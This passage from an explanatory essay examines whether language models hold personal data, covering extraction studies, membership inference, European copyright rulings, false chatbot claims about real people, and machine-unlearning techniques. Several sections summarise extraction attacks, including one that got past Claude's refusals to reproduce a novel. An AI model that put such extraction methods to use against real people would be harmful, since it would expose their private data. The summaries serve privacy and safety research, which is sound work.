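Francis and colleagues think the final version of the law leaves the question open. The law mentions systems without defining them, and a system includes the filters and interface around a model. An analysis prepared for legislators suggested that a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering the system's output, excluding the person's data from training, training the model further, or editing its weights. If a filter is enough, the law may not require anyone to decide whether the weights contain personal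 data. If a filter is not enough, a company that buys or licenses a model would take on the same duties as one that buys a database of personal information. The law also exempts much publicly available information, which is what web scrapers mostly collect.

Both the European test and the Californian wording depend on what a model can produce, and experiments can measure that.

### What models reproduce

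*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, was the first well-known demonstration that a large language model can reproduce its training data. The researchers studied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and selected 1,800 outputs that looked most like copies. They found that 604 were word-for-word passages from the training data. Not counting news reports, 46 of these passages named people, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Because the researchers had selected the most suspicious outputs, the one-third share that were copies does not show how often GPT-2 copied in ordinary use.

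In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of a passage from the training data and checked whether the models continued it exactly. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training text. The share rose steadily with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the data, and the length of the opening.

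These were raw models that only continued text. Developers train chatbots further to hold a conversation and refuse some requests, which hides memorised text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and others recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Nearly 17 per cent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as an email address or a phone number. ChatGPT had seemed to memorise almost nothing when they tested it in the usual way, so a regulator should not rely on ordinary conversations to decide whether a model is anonymous.

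Later measurements mostly use books, because researchers can check a long text easily. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage from that portion at least half the time. A similarly sized version of Meta's first Llama had memorised about 4 per cent. The models had memorised very little of most of the books tested.

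In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial systems released in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77 per cent of the same novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 about 70 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly 96 per cent, but only after the researchers got past its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4 per cent. So size and fame do not explain everything, and the developer's choices in training and safeguards also matter a great deal.

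### Is memorisation too rare to matter?

The main reply to the extraction studies is that models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated often in their training data, as Harry Potter is and most people's personal data is not. The evidence for this is good. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that a passage appearing ten times in the training data came out of a model about a thousand times as often as one appearing once. Removing duplicates before training therefore prevents much of the copying. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemma 2 models had memorised less than 0.1 per cent of the text it sampled, and that a minute part of this (0.00026 per cent) contained personal information, none of it highly sensitive. Google was testing its own product, but it used the same kind of measurement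 as Carlini's group, and the result shows how far the rate can fall.

Models also lack the room to keep everything. John Morris and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per weight, after training hundreds of small ones, partly on random strings that contain no patterns to learn. If this holds for a model with 8 billion weights, its capacity is

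8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

Developers train models of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than 0.002 bits of storage capacity per token. Ordinary text takes several bits per token even when well compressed, so the model can contain only a tiny fraction of its training text. The International Center for Law & Economics is right that memorisation is rare, if it means rare as a share of the training data.

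But personal facts are short. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a model of this size could in principle hold more than 800 million of them if it held nothing else. The EDPB suggests that developers record the ratio of training data to weights as evidence of anonymity. That ratio can support a claim of anonymity but cannot establish it, because the ratio is an average and the test for anonymity applies to each person.

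Not all memorised facts come from popular pages. Some passages that Carlini and colleagues recovered from GPT-2 appeared in only one training document, although a document may repeat a string many times. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. When data contain many rare types, each with only one or two examples, the most accurate model has to fit those examples individually because it has no other examples of the type to learn from. People with rare diseases are more exposed for this reason, as is anyone who has an unusual name and appears on one widely copied page.

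A well-made chatbot probably reveals nothing it learned from most private individuals, but it does reveal what it learned from some, and the developer does not know in advance who they are. Hamburg's claim that models never contain personal data is wrong, but it would also be wrong to presume that every model contains the personal data of everyone in its training set.

### Telling whether a record was used

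A model can also reveal personal information without reproducing any of it, if an outsider can tell that a person's record was in the training set. Researchers call attempts to determine this "membership inference". If a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, for example, knowing that someone's record was used reveals that they have HIV.

Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, can work well on small models. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues reported a median accuracy of 94 per cent against a model that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 shoppers' purchase records, where guessing would have scored 50. The tests do much worse on language models trained on huge collections of text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues found that existing tests barely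 beat guessing on models of up to 12 billion weights. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a method that takes far more computation, because it involves training many comparison models on known data. Given one passage from the training set and one from outside it, even their test picked the right one fewer than 70 times in 100 in realistic conditions, compared with 50 for guessing.

The low accuracy of tests for whether a person's data was used in training is reassuring for privacy, but it also makes it harder for people to prove that a developer used their data. Suppose a test correctly flags 10 per cent of the people in a training set and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. If 1,000 people in a population of a million were in the set, the test flags 100 of them and 9,990 people who were not. A person it flags has about a 1 per cent chance of having been in the set.

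Jie Zhang and colleagues examine these tests in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). They argue that nobody outside the company can measure how often a test wrongly reports that a record was used in training, because that requires copies of the model trained without the record. They accept better proof, such as a long, distinctive passage that the model repeats exactly, or random strings that an author planted in a page beforehand. Most people have neither, so they depend on the developer to search its own training data, as the French regulator expects it to do.

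### Copyright judges and the weights

Judges in copyright cases have had to decide whether weights contain particular songs and pictures, and some of their reasoning carries over.

On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI over German song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the case concerned the older models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court held that fixing a text in a model is a reproduction, and that outputting it in response to a simple prompt is another, according to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). It inferred from ChatGPT's output that the weights contained the lyrics.

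A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in a case between Getty Images, a picture agency, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* contrasts the two rulings. The judge found that the model stores patterns, that its weights do not directly store pixel values, and that she had no evidence that it had memorised any work.

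Much of the conflict between the Munich and London rulings comes from a difference in evidence. The Munich court had output that reproduced the lyrics, and the London court had no equivalent. Such evidence does exist for images. In a 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered near-copies of about a hundred, including a photograph of a named woman. A claimant who owned one of those images would have had a much better case than Getty. The study also supports the view that copying is rare, because more than 99.9 per cent of the images tested were not recovered, even though they were the likeliest to be memorised.

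The Munich court went further in 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the picture or song. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń asks whether an encoding that is probabilistic and that nobody can perceive directly should count as a reproduction. Nobody can hear an MP3 file without software either, so the lack of direct perception cannot settle the question. The probabilistic encoding is a more serious difference, because a player returns the same song every time and a chatbot may not.

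Other critics object to treating accidental memorisation as copying. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the Munich court misread how machine learning works, and *Lost in (incidental) memorization* describes memorisation as an unintentional error that the law could excuse as incidental inclusion. Whatever its merits in copyright, this argument fails in data protection, because the EDPB applies its test even to models not designed to give out personal data.

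*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) offers a definition of memorisation that fits both fields fairly well. A model has memorised a piece of training data only when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The copy then exists from training onwards, whether or not any user ever extracts it. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* contrasts this with the view of Larroyed (2025), who doubts that memorisation should be a legal concept at all.

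In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to find a copy in a model only where the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The EDPB's approach is similar, but its threshold is far lower, because a fact that takes real effort to extract may still have a more than insignificant chance of coming out.

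EU copyright law lets developers copy works to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the Munich judgment as applying this exception to AI training as long as the training does not lead to memorisation. A privacy regulator could similarly accept legitimate interest as a ground for learning patterns from people's posts, but not for keeping the posts in the model.

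Copyright is an imperfect guide to whether a model contains personal data, and it can mislead in either direction. It protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so a chatbot that states a patient's diagnosis in new words copies nothing but still discloses personal data. But GEMA's success with lyrics does not make it likely that a model holds a given person's address, because the lyrics of a hit song are all over the web and a private person's details usually are not.

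The EU's highest court may leave open for some time whether a trained model still contains personal data. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the Court without binding it, delivered an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses the trained model in a part on how training involves reproduction, but warns that his views on hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional. He treats training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and he advises the Court to declare the questions about it inadmissible. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers training on protected works generally lawful under the exception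 for text and data mining. If the judges follow his advice, their ruling will cover the answers that a chatbot builds from live web pages, but not what the weights contain.

### Crimes that never happened

A model can also produce personal data that was not in its training data. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It correctly stated the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to fine OpenAI and make the company delete the output and adjust the model.

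Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the correct details came from the training data or were correct by chance. The invented murders probably came from a general pattern. An otherwise unknown name often gets into the news because of a crime, and a model that has learned this will sometimes add a crime to a stranger's biography.

The GDPR still protects Holmen. The EDPB treats information about a person as personal data even when it is a model's inaccurate statistical inference, and the regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. But the board's test for whether a model is anonymous covers people whose data was used in training. A model could pass that test, contain no information about Holmen, and still generate the false claim that he is a murderer. The GDPR would then apply to the model's output but not to its weights. Hamburg's data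 protection authority would apply it only to the output in any case.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In 2024, an EDPB task force considered such warnings useful but not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy, and said that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to excuse breaking the GDPR. American law is more lenient. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025, partly because of the warnings and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim.

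By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story about Holmen. In other cases OpenAI seems to have blocked the name. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted briber, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the bribery. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. This stopped the false story, but it also meant that nobody could ask ChatGPT about him or any other Brian Hood.

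## Removing a person by retraining the model

OpenAI probably did not change the model's weights when it stopped ChatGPT from writing Brian Hood's name. The surest way to remove a person's data from the weights is to retrain the model without that data.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues at Stanford took up this problem after UK Biobank emailed one of them that participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Researchers had already trained thousands of models on the charity's records. UK Biobank does not expect anyone to undo finished analyses, but the Stanford group worked out what undoing one would involve in *Making AI Forget You* (2019).

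Researchers first had to define successful removal. Two training runs on the same data produce different models, so a developer cannot aim for a single model that would have existed without Ana's data. A procedure counts as exact unlearning if it produces each possible model exactly as often as retraining without her data would.

Retraining from scratch without a person's data always counts as removal, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation. Ginart and colleagues reduced it for k-means, a simple method that sorts records into groups around central points. One of their versions rounds the central points to a coarse grid, so removing a single record seldom moves a point, and the software retrains only when a point would move. Over 1,000 deletions from each of six data sets, their methods were on average more than 100 times faster than retraining after every deletion. The rounding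 version's speedup ranged from 584 times on one data set to about two times on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 measurements each. The researchers assumed one model, one database and one record per person.

### Splitting the data into shards

The best-known method for neural networks is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced. With 20 shards, it works like this:

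1. The developer divides the data into 20 shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the 20 models never exchange anything.
3. It adds the data in each shard slice by slice, and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it runs all 20 models and takes the most common answer.
5. When someone withdraws, it deletes their record, goes back to the copy it saved before their slice, and trains that one model again from there.

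The other 19 models never used the record, so the result is exact.

If the shards are equal and slicing is ignored, one request costs 5 per cent of a full retraining. For K requests that fall on shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^K)

because each shard escapes a single request with probability 0.95.

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain | Share of a full retraining |
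|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 6 | 30% |
| 20 | 13 | 64% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% |

UK Biobank's participants have chosen full withdrawal at a rate of roughly seven a month, and a charity of that size could benefit a lot from SISA. But the benefit depends on the number of requests, not their share of the data. If a chatbot had learned from 500 million people and one in a million withdrew each month, the 500 requests would almost certainly reach every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA's advantage ends at about three requests per shard.

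The arithmetic also assumes one record per person. Someone with 30 photographs scattered at random would be in about 16 of the 20 shards, so their request alone would take 79 per cent of the computation of a full retraining. A company can avoid this for its own customers by keeping each account in one shard, but not for strangers whose names turn up on web pages.

In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 requests on shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of photographs for which the model's top five guesses included the right answer fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each shard had only about 64 pictures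 per category. In a different test with ten shards, starting from a model trained on public images reduced this loss to under one point.

People in small groups may lose the most. If 40 patients in the data have a disease, each of the 20 shards holds two of them on average, which is too few for a model to learn much from. In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report that the EDPB published in 2025 without adopting its views, Shrishak warns that unlearning affects minority groups more and advises developers to check accuracy for each group afterwards. A chatbot would also need more computation to answer, since 20 full-sized models would have to run for every reply.

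### A guarantee that allows a small difference

A weaker standard permits cheaper methods. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that for any set of outcomes T,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. T could be all the models that give Ana's diagnosis when someone asks for it. Suppose that 1 per cent of models retrained without her would do so, by lucky guessing. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.0001, at most about 2.7 per cent of unlearned models may do so. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero.

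Unlearned weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal whose data the model was trained on. Suppose Ana is the only patient with a certain disease and the model has a weight for it. Without her record that weight would be exactly zero, so even a tiny nonzero value reveals that she was in the data.

For simple models, Guo and colleagues can meet the standard without retraining. In the kind of formula that predicted sepsis from heart rate, the total error is a bowl-shaped (convex) function of the weights. With a small penalty on large weights, it has a single lowest point, and training ends there wherever it starts. Removing one record moves the lowest point a little, and a formula estimates how far:

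new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ measures how strongly the person's record pulled on the weights, and H describes how steeply the bowl curves without that record.

The formula is exact for averages, such as the average hospital stay, which fell from 15 days to 5 when Ana's record was removed. In other cases it leaves a small error that could reveal that her record was used, so the developer hides the error by adding random noise during the original training. Each removal adds a little more error, and when the total passes a set limit, the developer has to retrain the model.

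In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds and retraining took 15.6 seconds. On a million photographs of scenes, a model that could handle more than 10,000 removals was right 83.3 per cent of the time, while an ordinary model was right 88.6 per cent of the time. Oddly shaped digits were the hardest to remove. Removing patients with unusual records would probably also use up the limit on removals fastest.

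### Why the proof fails for deep networks

A deep network's error has many low points, and the one where training ends depends on the starting weights and every step along the way. Ana's record may have nudged an early step towards one low point, and all the later steps followed from it. The formula estimates how that low point shifts when her record is removed, but it can't show whether training without her record would have ended at a different one. Guo and colleagues list models of this kind as unsupported.

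Later methods avoid this problem by adding random noise. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, cap the size of the weights or of each update, add the noise, and train further on only the remaining data. Their proof does not require the loss function to be bowl-shaped (convex). On a network with 20,000 weights, the method reached the same accuracy as retraining with 20 to 50 per cent less computation. In a harder test, where they retrained only the last layers of a larger network, it took 32 passes through the data, compared with 34 for retraining. They expect large models to be difficult because the noise does more damage as the number of weights grows, and language models have billions.

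*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that many other proofs require smooth error functions or particular kinds of curvature, which modern networks may not have. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) tailors the noise to the person being removed, but for noisy training it gives a full guarantee only for ridge regression, a simple linear model.

These conditions matter in practice. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) tested several methods on an image classifier. The researchers trained it repeatedly, each time including a random half of the images it might have to forget, and had software guess from the unlearned model which images had been included. If unlearning works, the guesses should be no better than chance. One method, whose proof holds only when the error function is bowl-shaped, had an ε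 of at least 142.5. Since e^142.5 is about 10^62, that guarantee is worthless. Two methods whose proofs cover deep networks passed. Koloskova and Koyejo had helped to develop one of them, and it passed even when the researchers loosened its guarantee to an ε of 100,000. Either it forgets far better than its proof guarantees, or the test is too weak to detect what it fails to forget.

### Limiting each person's influence from the start

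A developer could instead limit how much any one record affects the model in the first place. Differential privacy applies the same inequality to training itself, comparing a model trained on everyone with one trained on everyone but one person. During training, software caps how far any single record can move the weights and then adds noise. If Ana leaves, the developer can keep the model as it is, because training without her would have been almost as likely to produce the same model.

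Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy does not erase a person's data. It leaves the person's influence on the model small but not zero, and with ε at zero the model could not learn from anyone. They are right that this falls short of exact unlearning. But differential privacy fits the EDPB's test for anonymity rather well, since the test concerns how likely it is that someone could extract a person's data.

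Making removal possible reduces a model's accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared two ways to allow the removal of ten people's data from a model that reads house numbers. With ε at about 0.1, a network trained entirely with differential privacy was right 22.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 71.2 per cent when they used differential privacy only for the lower layers and their removal formula for the last one.

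The guarantee also weakens as more people leave. If ε is 0.1 for one person, it is 10 for a hundred people, which allows the probability of a given result to differ by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, depending on whether their data was used. Koloskova and colleagues encountered this problem when removing a tenth of the data. Their method reached 60 per cent accuracy on a set of images in 100 categories, while differentially private training never exceeded 20 per cent, even with a much looser guarantee.

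In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights trained with differential privacy. Google rated its performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so it gives weaker protection to someone mentioned on many pages. Shrishak suggests combining differential privacy with regular retirement of models. The developer would delete a departing person's record immediately and retrain when enough people had left for their combined data to make a difference.

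### What blocks retraining at scale

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs. Stanford's AI Index estimated about $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024. If 10,000 people withdrew together, that would come to $17,000 per person. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the final training run of its V3 model, also from 2024, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Time can be as much of a problem as money. Meta's account of the Llama run covers 54 days, longer than the month CNIL normally allows for answering a request, and the developer must then repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests.

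Even with enough money to retrain the model, a developer may not find all of a person's data. Web pages may identify Ana by a nickname, a misspelt surname or a photograph, and many pages with her name will be about other people. Suppose that she appears on 20 pages and that a search catches each one independently with probability 0.9. The chance of catching all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. Retraining after an incomplete search achieves exact unlearning only for the pages that the search found.

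The developer must also have kept the training data, despite the usual privacy advice to delete early. Sharded training adds to what it must store, because 20 shards with 50 slices each leave up to a thousand saved copies of weights, which may themselves retain personal data. For least-squares models, the developer may not need to keep all the data. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) come close to the retrained result using only the data to be removed and a small sample of the rest, and they tried the method on UK Biobank data. But they designed it to correct models skewed by bad data, and they do not promise that it leaves no trace of the removed records.

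### Copies that nobody can recall

Even a perfect retraining changes only the developer's own copy. Meta's Llama models had passed a billion downloads by March 2025, though many of these will have been repeat downloads. Users adapt these models, combine them and publish the results. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) is named after the descendants that nobody upstream can trace. Releasing a new version of the original does not repair these descendants, because each has had further training of its own.

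Cell lines, like AI models, can be hard to trace once they spread. In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler showed that many supposedly separate human lines were HeLa, which had contaminated the cultures without anyone noticing. Scientists could discover this because HeLa cells carry Henrietta Lacks's genes, and a laboratory can test any vial for them today. A model descended from Llama may not carry a comparable mark of the people in its training data. Laboratories now commonly send cells under contracts that forbid passing them on, so they know who has them. A developer that sells a model to ten hospitals can keep track of it in much the same way, but one that publishes the weights cannot.

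Releasing a corrected version can expose the person who was removed. In the hospital example, anyone who sees an average stay of 15 days for four patients and then 5 days for three can work out that the missing patient stayed 4 × 15 − 3 × 5 = 45 days. Graßhoff and colleagues cite research that reconstructed deleted records from real models by comparing the models before and after deletion. This is a reason to remove people in large batches, since the difference between versions then mixes many records together.

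### What the law can demand

Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that developers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements on erasure and correction. What a developer must do about copies depends on how it released the model. If it only sells access, it can update its own copy. If it gave the model to known recipients, it must tell them about the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it published the model, it must take reasonable steps to inform others of the erasure, given the technology and the cost. That last duty does not apply when the developer corrects a false claim about someone.

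Lawyers disagree about whether a person can insist on retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues quote Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, who argued in 2023 that Article 17 supports such a request because full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong, because sharded training also has a proven guarantee. CNIL's view that cost can justify a refusal is more workable for a single request, since spending $170 million to remove one person's posts would be disproportionate to almost any harm the posts could do.

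The greater risk is that developers use technical difficulty as a general excuse. CNIL accepts that a developer usually cannot identify a particular person within a model, and Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this position could let developers refuse almost every request. A fair reading would at least require developers to run the test prompts that CNIL asks for.

Shrishak's main recommendation is to train only on fully anonymised data, which would avoid these duties. That is realistic for a sepsis predictor but hardly for a chatbot expected to name the president of France. His advice on preparation is more widely useful. Developers can record where each piece of data came from, log every change to the model, and put the data that people are most likely to withdraw into a few shards. A hospital could go further by taking a model trained on public data and training only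 its last layer on patients' records. Guo and colleagues tested that design on film reviews, and removing a review took 0.07 seconds, compared with about a minute for retraining. When a developer objects to the cost of retraining, a regulator should therefore consider how much of that cost the developer could have avoided by planning for withdrawals before training.

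## Making a trained model forget without retraining

A developer that did not plan for withdrawals and does not want to pay for a new training run can try to change the weights of its existing model. Approximate unlearning aims for a model that behaves roughly as if it had never seen the removed data. The developer usually trains the finished model briefly on two more collections of text. The forget set holds what the model should unlearn, such as the web pages that mention Ana, and the retain set is a sample of what it should still know.

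### Training in reverse

Ordinary training shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes one sign for text from the forget set:

new weight = old weight + η × (∂L/∂w)

Each step now makes the model a little worse at predicting the words on Ana's pages. Most researchers mix in ordinary training on the retain set to protect everything else. In a survey of the field, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the goal of most such methods as making this sum as small as possible:

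λ₁ × (removal loss) + λ₂ × (error on the retain set) + γ × (distance from the original weights)

The removal loss measures how much of the forget set is left, and each method defines it differently. In gradient ascent, it is the negative of the error on the forget set. The developer chooses λ₁, λ₂ and γ according to how important it considers each part.

Gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the data to be forgotten, tends to wreck the model when used on its own. The error on a word the model gave probability p is −ln(p), which has no upper limit. It is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and 9.2 when p is 0.0001. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) points out that the method has no built-in stopping point.

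Gradient ascent also pushes harder as it goes on. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the correct word's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that word's probability, so the push is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The push is therefore strongest on words the model has already stopped predicting. These include "the" and "hospital" as well as Ana's name, and the weights that predict them on her pages also predict them everywhere else.

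### Limiting the damage

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement, usually called NPO, that fades out as the model forgets. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The removal loss is

(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting, often 0.1. The loss cannot fall below zero. Each step equals the gradient ascent step multiplied by

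2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. As r shrinks towards zero, the multiplier does too.

The multiplier depends a lot on the length of the text. If a one-word answer has become ten times less likely, r is 0.1 and the push still has 89 per cent of its full strength. For a hundred-word post in which every word has become ten times less likely, r is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the push has practically stopped. A later version, SimNPO, adjusts for length and drops the comparison with the original model. Gentler methods also forget less. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

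Di Gennaro and colleagues deal with the stopping problem directly. Their method, MASC, lowers the score of the next word in a forgotten passage only until the model's best alternatives can compete with it, and training ends once this holds for enough of the forget set. They also prove a limit on copying. If the correct next token has a probability of at most ρ in at least a share 1 − α of the positions in a passage of T tokens, then

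P(the model reproduces the whole passage) ≤ ρ^((1 − α)T)

With ρ at 0.5, α at 0.1 and a passage of 20 tokens, the limit is 0.5¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000. On standard tests, the method did about as well as competing methods in much less time. The proof covers only exact copying, so a chatbot that states Ana's diagnosis in new words would not break the limit.

### Scrambling and overwriting

Some methods edit the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as text passes through the network. A widely used one, RMU, trains the model to make this sum small:

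‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the representation at one chosen layer of the edited model, h₀ is the representation at the same layer of the original, u is a random direction, and c sets how far the edit pushes h in that direction. Text like the forget set then produces a meaningless pattern at that layer, so the later layers receive little usable information. Text from the retain set should produce the same pattern as before.

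A model scrambled in this way behaves differently from one that never saw Ana's pages. If a user asks about her, a model that never saw them will usually write something fluent and vague, while the scrambled model may write nonsense, which suggests to the user that somebody removed something.

In knowledge editing, the developer changes the model's weights so that it answers a question about Ana with a chosen replacement. This can work well for an outdated fact, but if the developer replaces Ana's true diagnosis with an invented one, the new personal data is false, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

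### Filters

All of these methods change the model's weights, but a developer can also use a filter that leaves them unchanged. The developer can block questions about Ana before they reach the model, check the answers before users see them, or add a hidden instruction telling the chatbot not to discuss her. The developer can also adjust the model's scores as it writes. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes training a helper model to remember the forget set and forget the rest, then subtracting its scores from the main model's at every word. The answers stay fluent, but the developer has to build a second model that knows about Ana and little else.

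Ordinary filters have a milder form of the same problem, since software can only block information it can recognise. A developer that filters out Ana's diagnosis probably has to keep a record of her name, and perhaps of the diagnosis too.

### Invented authors and Harry Potter

To test whether a model behaves as if it had never seen some data, researchers need to compare it with a model that never saw them. For data about a real person, that requires expensive retraining, and a stray page about the person may still be in the training data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using 200 fictional authors, with GPT-4 writing 20 questions and answers about each. In a first attempt, most of the fictional authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and their book titles often included "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers specified details such as birthplace and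 parents' jobs beforehand.

They then trained an existing model further on all 200 authors, and a second copy only on the authors to be kept. An unlearning method starts from the first copy and has to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question, the researchers calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer

The TOFU benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten facts about invented authors by comparing it with a copy never trained on those facts. For each question, it divides the probability the model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to the right one, adjusting for length. The right answer is reworded so that a model cannot pass by avoiding one phrasing. Suppose the fully trained model gives the right answer 0.5 and wrong ones 0.05, a ratio of 0.1, while the never-trained copy gives each 0.2, a ratio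 of 1. If heavy unlearning pushes the right answer down to 0.01 while wrong ones stay at 0.2, the ratio is 20, which is also far from the never-trained copy's. A statistical test compares the two models' ratios, and its p-value, between 0 and 1, is the method's "forget quality", with higher values meaning less evidence of a difference. A separate score measures what the model should retain about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

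None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. Later in 2024, the helper-model method scored 0.99 on the smallest task, but that task has only 40 questions, so a statistical test on it will miss many real differences.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods of making a model forget against six criteria, using models with 7 billion weights and real texts (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books). Three of the criteria cover what the data's owner would want, and the other three cover what the developer would want.

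| Criterion | What it would mean for Ana's posts | Results in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | The model cannot continue a post word for word | Most methods succeeded to some degree |
| No recall | It cannot answer questions about what the posts said | Most methods succeeded to some degree |
| No trace of use | Nobody can tell that the posts were in the training data | Only one method avoided severe leaks |
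| Other abilities kept | It still answers questions about everything else | Often a clear loss |
| Large removals | It copes with many posts at once | The methods that forgot best did badly |
| Repeated requests | It copes when other people write in later | The methods that forgot best did badly |

Most methods failed the third criterion, which a method can fail in two ways. The model may still predict Ana's posts unusually well, which means it was trained on them, or it may predict them far worse than ordinary posts it wasn't trained on, which means the developer has probably tried to remove them.

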